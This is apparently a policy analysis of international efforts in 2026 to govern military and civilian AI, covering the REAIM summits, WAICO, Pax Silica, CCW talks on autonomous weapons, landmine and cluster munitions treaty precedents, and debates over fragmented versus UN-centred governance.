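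Counting states also gives each of them the same weight. When the United States declined to endorse the 2026 REAIM text, the count fell by only one, even though several leading frontier AI developers are based there. Malta and Ukraine each count once, although of the two only Ukraine is using AI-enabled drones in a war.

A government can endorse the REAIM text without changing what its army does, either because the army already tests software and trains operators or because nobody will check whether it does. WAICO membership will cost money, but it too may reveal little about a government's approach to security.

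States also sent officials of different rank to sign the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan sent a deputy prime minister. Vietnam's signatory was the chargé d'affaires at its embassy in Beijing, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This does not prove that Kazakhstan is more committed, since Vietnam may have sent an embassy official because it was quicker.

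### Five governments

| State | Has accepted | Has not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| United States | NATO's principles; the 2023 and 2024 REAIM texts; both Pax Silica declarations; the New Delhi summit text; signature of the Council of Europe's treaty | The 2026 REAIM text; the Paris summit text; ratification of the treaty; WAICO |
| China | WAICO; the 2023 REAIM text; the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi summit texts | The 2024 and 2026 REAIM texts; the 2024 Seoul AI summit statement |
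| India | Both Pax Silica declarations; membership of the G7 code's Friends Group | WAICO; the 2026 REAIM text |
| Kazakhstan | The first Pax Silica declaration; WAICO | The San Francisco Declaration; the 2026 REAIM text |
| Kenya | WAICO; the 2026 REAIM text; membership of the AI measurement network | Either Pax Silica declaration |

No AI treaty yet binds any of the five, because the Council of Europe's treaty and WAICO's agreement both need more ratifications to enter into force.

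The United States has recently favoured commitments that leave it free to set its own policy. At the Pax Silica summit in June, Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the coalition, said governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National. The United States does accept restrictions that it controls. At the time of the summit, it was using export controls to block foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models.

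China's record on military AI is similar. It has endorsed only the least specific of the three REAIM texts, and its strongest commitment in legal form, the WAICO treaty, does not cover the military.

India has joined the coalition that promises access to chips and models but has not endorsed the latest text on how armies should use AI. It may value supply chains more than summit declarations, but a government that wanted to keep its military options open would make the same choices.

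Kazakhstan has not broken any promise by joining both Pax Silica and WAICO, because Pax Silica's declaration creates no legal duty and WAICO's agreement does not require members to use Chinese technology. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, shows that the Kazakh signatory is also minister of artificial intelligence, so the office responsible for AI in Kazakhstan was directly involved.

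A conflict could still arise over a particular project. Suppose Kazakhstan bought American AI chips under a licence that barred Chinese companies from using them, and WAICO then proposed a training centre where Chinese engineers would run models on those chips. Kazakhstan would have to refuse, buy other chips or risk losing the licence. The pressure would come from American export law rather than from the text of either agreement.

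Kenya is the only one of the five to have endorsed the 2026 REAIM text. It can also learn about testing from the measurement network and apply for WAICO's courses. Its record suggests that a government can work with China on civilian AI and still endorse a text on military AI that China has declined.

### Armies, intelligence services and nuclear weapons

Binding AI law does not cover military use. The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's treaty and WAICO's agreement all exclude defence in some form, and governments have not yet agreed a protocol on autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law still applies to any attack, but it does not specify how many tests targeting software must pass.

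Suppose a Turkish company sold an armed drone with such software to a government that had made no promises about AI. Türkiye has accepted NATO's principles and endorsed the latest REAIM text, but no body in the table would examine the sale. If the drone later struck a bus, investigators would depend on whatever records the contract required the company to keep.

Intelligence services have even fewer AI rules to follow. REAIM's texts cover military intelligence, such as software that searches drone video for vehicles, but not a civilian agency's use of AI to search millions of phone calls. National security exemptions can also exclude that use from both the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty, leaving it constrained by human rights law and the courts of the agency's own country. The Five Eyes guidance, which comes largely from intelligence services, covers how to protect AI systems and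 doesn't limit their use for spying.

Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea, belong to at least one body in the table. Yet REAIM's 2024 text, which China did not endorse, is the only one from these bodies known to call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Biden and President Xi jointly affirmed the need for such control in November 2024, but other governments could not join their statement. Nobody has a way to verify that the two countries maintain this control, because letting outsiders inspect their nuclear command systems would expose some of their most closely guarded secrets.

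### States on almost none of the lists

The REAIM list, WAICO's 37 named signatories and the 23 identified Pax Silica states together include 87 of the UN's 193 members. Adding NATO, the EU, ASEAN, the signatories of the Council of Europe's treaty and the countries behind the 2023 cyber guidelines brings the total to 104. That leaves 89 states, or 46% of the UN's membership, outside all of these groups and agreements. The number outside could be as low as 87, because two Pax Silica signatories are unidentified.

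| Region | States on none of these lists |
|---|---|
| Africa | 38 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 20 |
| Asia and the Middle East | 18 |
| Pacific islands | 12 |
| Europe (Monaco) | 1 |

These 89 states include Bangladesh, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Egypt and Mexico, each with more than 100 million people. Some of the 89 have endorsed a text from the AI summits, supported an earlier REAIM text or joined the G7 code's Friends Group, so fewer than 89 have made no promise. The African states belong to the African Union, whose common position on AI and security is unfinished. The Pacific island states belong to no regional body in the table.

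Some governments absent from these lists work on the issue elsewhere. Mexico helped lead the push for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in November 2026, and Egypt and Sierra Leone co-sponsored that autumn's General Assembly draft. These governments may see little value in another voluntary text. Others may be absent because their foreign ministries have only a handful of diplomats and struggle to follow a dozen separate processes.

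Foreign AI still reaches countries that have not joined these commitments. When a hospital in Bangladesh buys access to an American or Chinese model, its protection depends on Bangladeshi law, the supplier's safeguards and the contract terms the hospital can negotiate.

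## How commitments pass between these bodies and the United Nations

Bangladesh, Egypt and the 87 other states that are on none of those lists each have a vote in the UN General Assembly. A commitment made in an alliance or at a summit reaches most of them only if a government brings it to the Assembly. The UN also asks regional organisations to do work it cannot easily do itself. Twice since 1996, governments have left a blocked UN forum to write their own weapons treaty.

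### Two summit hosts go to New York

The Netherlands and South Korea, which began the REAIM summits, also sponsored the General Assembly's two resolutions on military AI, 79/239 in 2024 and 80/58 in 2025. A sponsor drafts a text, revises it until enough delegations accept it, and puts it to a vote. RSIS describes the resolutions as a way of bringing ideas from the summits to more states.

Some of REAIM's ideas survived this better than others.

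| In REAIM | In the General Assembly |
|---|---|
| The subject, AI "in the military domain" | Kept, in the title of resolution 79/239 |
| "Responsible", the first word of REAIM's name | Not in the title |
| International law applies to military AI | Kept, for every stage of a system's life |
| Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons (Seoul text) | In a separate resolution, 80/23, which no nuclear-armed state supported |
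| Governments should take practical steps at home, such as training operators and keeping logs (A Coruña text) | No equivalent request; resolution 80/58 came two months before this text and set up three days of talks |

The sponsors gained much wider support at the United Nations. Resolution 80/58 received 167 votes, while only 45 states have endorsed the latest REAIM text. China did not vote against the resolution or abstain, but it declined to endorse the REAIM text two months later. To gain this wider support, the sponsors had to accept a resolution that offers only a shared subject, a legal starting point and more discussion. The REAIM text is more useful to a defence ministry that wants to know how to test targeting software.

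Some observers blame the UN talks for REAIM's loss of support. RSIS calls this misleading because the same two governments were behind both. Their role suggests they didn't intend the talks to weaken REAIM, but the talks could still have drawn other governments away from it. A foreign ministry can now show its interest in military AI by attending the UN talks, without endorsing a summit text with more demanding terms for its army. Many governments had also said in the 2025 regional consultations that they preferred UN forums.

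### One speaker for many governments

Groups of states can also present a shared position in UN talks through a single speaker. At the CCW's previous review conference, in December 2021, Venezuela spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, and Guatemala spoke for a smaller group, the G13, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*. The African Group's statements in 2026 worked the same way.

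Venezuela and Guatemala are parties to the CCW, so they could speak by right. The European Union is only an observer and needs the parties' permission, so Russia was able to hold up the November 2026 conference by disputing the EU's speaking rights. In the personal view of Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, many delegations now see the EU as a "disruptive actor" (quoted in Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). He said they think it hypocritical because it speaks up strongly about Ukraine but has been relatively silent about Gaza and the attacks on Iran.

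The EU could avoid the problem by having a member state read its statement, but it would still need a common position on the main question. In November, Austria, France and Germany each wanted a different kind of instrument. On 30 November the foreign affairs committee of Austria's parliament was still asking the government to work towards a common EU position, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026). Losing the floor probably harmed the EU less than it would have harmed the African Group, which had agreed on what it wanted.

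### The UN sends work back to the regions

In his 2025 report on military AI, António Guterres asked for regional confidence-building measures. Neighbouring armies are often the most likely to misread each other, and they may already have military contacts they can use.

Measures to reduce the risk of conflict over cyber attacks have already passed between the UN and regional bodies. After UN experts recommended confidence-building measures, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include Russia and the United States, agreed on 11 voluntary ones in 2013 and five more in 2016. Under one of them, each state names officials whom others can contact during an incident. Regional bodies in Asia and the Americas made similar arrangements. In 2024 the UN opened a global directory of such contacts, which made the practice available to states whose own region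 had nothing like it.

A version for military AI could be equally simple. If a group of surveillance drones lost its satellite signal and drifted over a border, their duty officer could call a named counterpart on the other side and explain that nobody had ordered the flight. The two armies would need to agree beforehand who answers the phone at night and what the caller may reveal about the drones.

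The cyber measures also show how little this achieves between governments that intend to harm each other. A contact list helps with accidents but not with deliberate attacks. In December 2015, two years after Russia accepted the OSCE's first measures, hackers whom Western governments link to Russian military intelligence cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine.

No regional organisation is known to have adopted a comparable set of measures for military AI. Russia and NATO countries could discuss one in the OSCE, but it works by consensus and has struggled to agree on much since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. ASEAN's meetings with outside defence ministers may be more promising, since China, Russia and the United States all attend.

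### How governments banned landmines and cluster munitions

In May 1996 the CCW's parties finished a long negotiation on landmines. They restricted anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off by stepping on them, but still let armies use them. That October Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised most of the diplomats there when he closed the meeting by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty.

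Austria wrote the first draft of the Mine Ban Convention, which forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The final talks in Oslo were for governments that had already accepted the goal of a ban, and the rules allowed them to decide by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The others refused, and the United States did not join the convention.

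The ban on cluster munitions, which are shells or bombs that scatter many smaller explosives, came about in a similar way. Israel fired up to four million of these explosives into southern Lebanon in 2006, and many exploded only when a farmer or child later touched them. In November 2006, after the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban, Norway announced that it would hold its own conference. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 states agreed to aim for a treaty, and 107 adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008.

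| | Mine Ban Convention | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Leading governments | Canada, with Austria, Belgium, Norway, South Africa and others | Norway, with Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru |
| From first invitation to signing | About 14 months | About 25 months |
| Signed at the ceremony | 122 states, December 1997 | 94 states, December 2008 |
| Parties in 2026 | About 160 | About 110 |
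| Military powers outside | China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea, United States | The same seven, along with Brazil, Türkiye and Ukraine |
| Withdrawals | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Lithuania |

Both groups of governments later worked through the UN again. The UN secretary-general keeps the official text of both treaties, and the General Assembly votes every year on resolutions supporting them. The CCW's own talks on cluster munitions continued after Norway's conference until 2011, when the United States and others backed a weaker protocol that would have restricted only some of the weapons. Governments that had already accepted the full ban used the CCW's consensus rule to help defeat the protocol, which protected the stricter treaty.

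### What the treaties did to states that stayed out

The Mine Ban Convention's parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty also seems to have influenced some states that did not join. The United States never joined, but it has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and for many years it moved its policy closer to the treaty. This was probably in part because using a weapon that most of its allies had banned would have been embarrassing.

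That restraint broke down during the war in Ukraine. The United States gave Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Russia, which belongs to neither of the treaties banning these weapons, has used both extensively in the war.

Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty took effect in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Convention that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, and they argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that Russia was free to use. Of the five, only Finland is on the list of states that endorsed the 2026 REAIM text.

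A party to the Mine Ban Convention can normally leave six months after giving notice, but a state at war has to wait until the fighting ends. Ukraine therefore could not leave. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty has no clause that allows this.

The withdrawals involve about 3% of the treaty's members, all in one region, and have not spread more widely. Still, they show a weakness in any treaty that a likely enemy has not joined. The Baltic states had followed the treaty for about two decades, and Finland and Poland for about 13 years, but all five left once they no longer felt safe. Members of an autonomous weapons treaty without Russia would face the same pressure from the start, because autonomous drones are developing fastest in the war that frightened these five governments.

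### Who wants to leave the CCW now

On 21 November 2026, the day the review conference ended, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue elsewhere. Løvold reached the same conclusion that day. Rauf was more cautious. He told Deen that an "Oslo Process" for autonomous weapons depends on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the majority is willing to act if it produces nothing.

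A process of this kind needs a government to host it, pay for it and tolerate the annoyance of larger states. No government is known to have offered. Austria would be a natural candidate, since it drafted the mine treaty and helped to lead the talks on cluster munitions. Its foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, called the Geneva outcome disappointing and promised to keep working for rules, according to Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper. But on 30 November Austria's parliamentary committee unanimously passed a resolution asking her to pursue a binding ban "especially" within the UN, and the resolution does not mention a separate process.

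The committee mainly debated whether Austria should legislate before an international ban was agreed. The Greens wanted a national law against fully autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and select human targets. David Stögmüller, a Green member, argued that Austria could not credibly ask others for a ban it had not adopted itself. Gudrun Kugler of the governing People's Party agreed with nearly all of this but had reservations about Austria acting alone, APA-OTS reported. Two precedents support Stögmüller's position. Belgium outlawed anti-personnel mines in 1995, two years before the treaty banning them, and Austria outlawed cluster munitions in 2007, a year before the treaty on those weapons.

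People have predicted a walkout before. After the 2021 review conference also failed, Amnesty International UK compared the situation to the one that led to the two earlier treaties. Campaigners quoted by UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, expected work on a new treaty to start in 2022, but it did not. Governments instead held regional conferences and turned to the General Assembly. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* describes these moves as part of a search for alternatives. They put pressure on the CCW but did not replace it.

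The new mandate may also make it harder for governments to justify negotiating outside the CCW. Belgium told the General Assembly's First Committee in October that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW, Løvold reported. The conference did fail to adopt one. But a government that finds this unacceptable still has to explain why it should fund a rival conference when the experts are due to report in 2028. The states that resisted a treaty gave up relatively little in November and gained, among other things, two more years in which leaving looks premature.

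### Would the method suit autonomous weapons?

Enough states are open to a binding instrument on autonomous weapons to start talks outside the United Nations. Norway began the talks on cluster munitions with 46 states, while 98 supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, or were open to negotiating one, in November 2026. Four of the seven governments that proposed a protocol that autumn (Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand) belonged to the small group that led the cluster munitions talks. They would also have a draft to work from. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, advised states that want an instrument to build on the CCW experts' draft, whichever forum they choose.

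Negotiators can agree on a treaty even when its terms are hard to define. In Dublin, they had to decide which weapons counted as cluster munitions. They exempted weapons containing fewer than ten explosives, provided that each explosive weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. In practice, this exempts some artillery shells that release two small projectiles, each of which uses its own sensors to search for a tank. The treaty thus treats a limited kind of autonomous targeting as a safety feature, because a projectile that can find a tank by itself is less likely to end up unexploded in a field. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to say whether such shells are allowed.

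Checking compliance would be harder. The Mine Ban Convention gives each party four years to destroy its stockpile, and observers can watch the mines being destroyed. Suppose instead that an army owns 10,000 attack drones that need an operator's approval for each target. A software update could remove that step overnight without changing how the drones look. Inspectors would need access to the software and to records of how the army had used it, which governments guard more closely than mine stockpiles.

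The military stakes are also higher than they were for landmines. By the 1990s many retired generals were willing to say that their armies could manage without anti-personnel mines, but few would say this of autonomy today. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that the Trump administration promised in its 2025 National Security Strategy that the United States would dominate autonomous weapons, and that a Pentagon memo in January 2026 set out a plan to speed up military AI. Washington might object much more to its allies giving up weapons it expects to fight with than it did to their giving up landmines.

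The cluster munitions treaty allows its members to take part in operations with states that still use the weapons. A similar clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons would let Belgium or Norway sign it and still take part in NATO operations with allies that had not. It would also allow a Belgian officer to help plan an operation in which American drones chose their own targets.

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons also have less to show the public than the campaign against landmines, which could introduce diplomats to people who had lost a leg. They rely more on warnings and opinion polls. In one poll, published in October 2026, 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, was behind the poll. Respondents gave up nothing by expressing support, and the result is little evidence of whether they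 would still agree if they thought a ban might weaken their own army.

The method would therefore probably produce a treaty quickly. Most of its members would be states with few autonomous weapons, and it would influence other states through embarrassment, export rules and pressure from allies. These pressures worked reasonably well for landmines over 25 years. Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, asks whether agreements on military AI can affect what happens on the ground when the most powerful states openly sideline them. The history of the mine treaty suggests they can, as long as those states do not think the weapon is vital.

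Supporters could also stay in the UN and change the voting rule. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a UN conference that worked by consensus. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to three. China abstained but joined the treaty seven years later. This option fits the Austrian committee's wording, and it would give every UN member a place in the talks, including states that could not afford to attend a series of conferences in different countries. It would also let opponents attend and spend months weakening the draft, a problem Canada and Norway had largely avoided by inviting governments that shared their aim.

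### The argument over fragmentation

Scholars disagree about whether having so many bodies helps. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a study from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, argues that it does. The researchers analysed 327 documents that APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20 issued between 2015 and 2024. They used a language model to sort the material by theme, then checked the quotations by hand and mapped how the themes were connected.

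Turobov and colleagues found that all four organisations prioritised the same ten themes, among them the digital economy, education, gender equality and climate, but used different tools. To reduce bias in algorithms, for example, APEC favours letting companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision, while the African Union promises data that better represent Africans. They call this functional equivalence, meaning that countries can work together without identical laws if their rules serve the same purpose. They also argue that training and help from other members can secure compliance where nobody can punish violations.

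The study usefully corrects the idea that everyone must choose between Washington, Beijing and Brussels, but parts of it go further than the evidence. The documents show what officials wanted, not whether any algorithm became less biased. The study also describes a "global majority" with 62% of the world's GDP as rejecting the choice between the United States and China, but that figure is APEC's share, and APEC includes both countries.

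The argument is also weaker for security, which is not one of the ten themes. Two neighbouring countries can use different procedures to review a targeting system, and both may catch the same fault. But for some risks, the weakest rule matters most. If one country stops a company from publishing a model that helps people make biological weapons and another allows it, the first country's rule protects nobody once the model is online.

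In his 2025 report, Guterres recorded the opposing complaint that outside initiatives could fragment the discussion. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs had made a sharper version of this argument about international law in general in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007). They argued that powerful states benefit from many narrow forums, because weaker states find it harder to form coalitions across them and powerful states can move from a forum they dislike to another.

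Both great powers have recently behaved much as Benvenisti and Downs would expect. The United States voted against the General Assembly's resolution on military AI and, within the same fortnight, launched Pax Silica, where it sets the agenda. China founded WAICO when it could have negotiated over a body inside the UN. But weaker states also choose forums that suit them. Canada and Norway did so to get around the great powers, and the Caribbean states that do not belong to the CCW did so to be heard at all. A government needs military power less than it needs the money and staff to run a conference, which most states still lack.

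Duplication takes up diplomats' time. In 2026 a diplomat responsible for military AI could have spent 20 days in meetings: two at the REAIM summit in Spain, ten with the CCW's experts, three at the UN's informal exchanges and five at the review conference. That total excludes preparation and the First Committee's autumn session in New York. A large foreign ministry can assign a different person to each process, but in a small one the same diplomat may have to cover them all, along with trade, refugees and public health.

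Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp concluded in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that a single strong organisation could coordinate policy and discourage forum shopping, but might be slow and brittle, and would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. They warned that getting stuck with a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. The CCW is a small example of what they feared. It has the members and the mandate, but for 23 years its voting rule has kept it from adopting a protocol.

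The REAIM resolutions fit the more optimistic view, since two middle powers tried out a subject at their own summits and then persuaded most UN members to take it up. But the UN gained only a subject and a series of meetings, and no outside body has yet passed on a duty that a government would find inconvenient.

### The American objection and the reply

When the Security Council discussed AI in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, said the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued for national sovereignty and cooperation between governments rather than bureaucratic management.

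There are serious arguments against regulating AI through the United Nations. Countries that do not build advanced AI hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, and they could favour rules that burden others. A global regulator could also be slow to correct a mistake, and governments that censor their own citizens would help choose its staff.

The UN's scientific panel, the Global Dialogue and the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI give the UN no power to control AI. The closest thing to central control over frontier models in 2026 was a US order in June that led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models worldwide, a decision on which no other government had a vote.

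Without the UN, many governments would have no seat in international AI talks. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries belonged to all of them. Some of the 118 now have another forum in WAICO, whose terms China played a large part in writing.

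They reply to Washington that AI affects them whether or not they build it. Drones kill people in Sudan, which has no say in how manufacturers design them, and a clinic in Fiji may depend on a model that a foreign government can switch off. Even without a global regulator, these states can use the UN to ask questions in public, put a subject on the agenda and make a powerful state vote against something on the record, as the United States has now done on both autonomous weapons and military AI.

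That influence ends when a decision requires something only a few countries have. If the General Assembly voted by a large majority for wider access to advanced chips, TSMC could still supply only customers with the right licences. If it asked every developer to publish its test results, a company in California could decline. States with only a UN seat can shape what governments think they ought to do, but to change what a company or an army does, they need the help of a government that can write a contract, refuse a licence or impose a fine.
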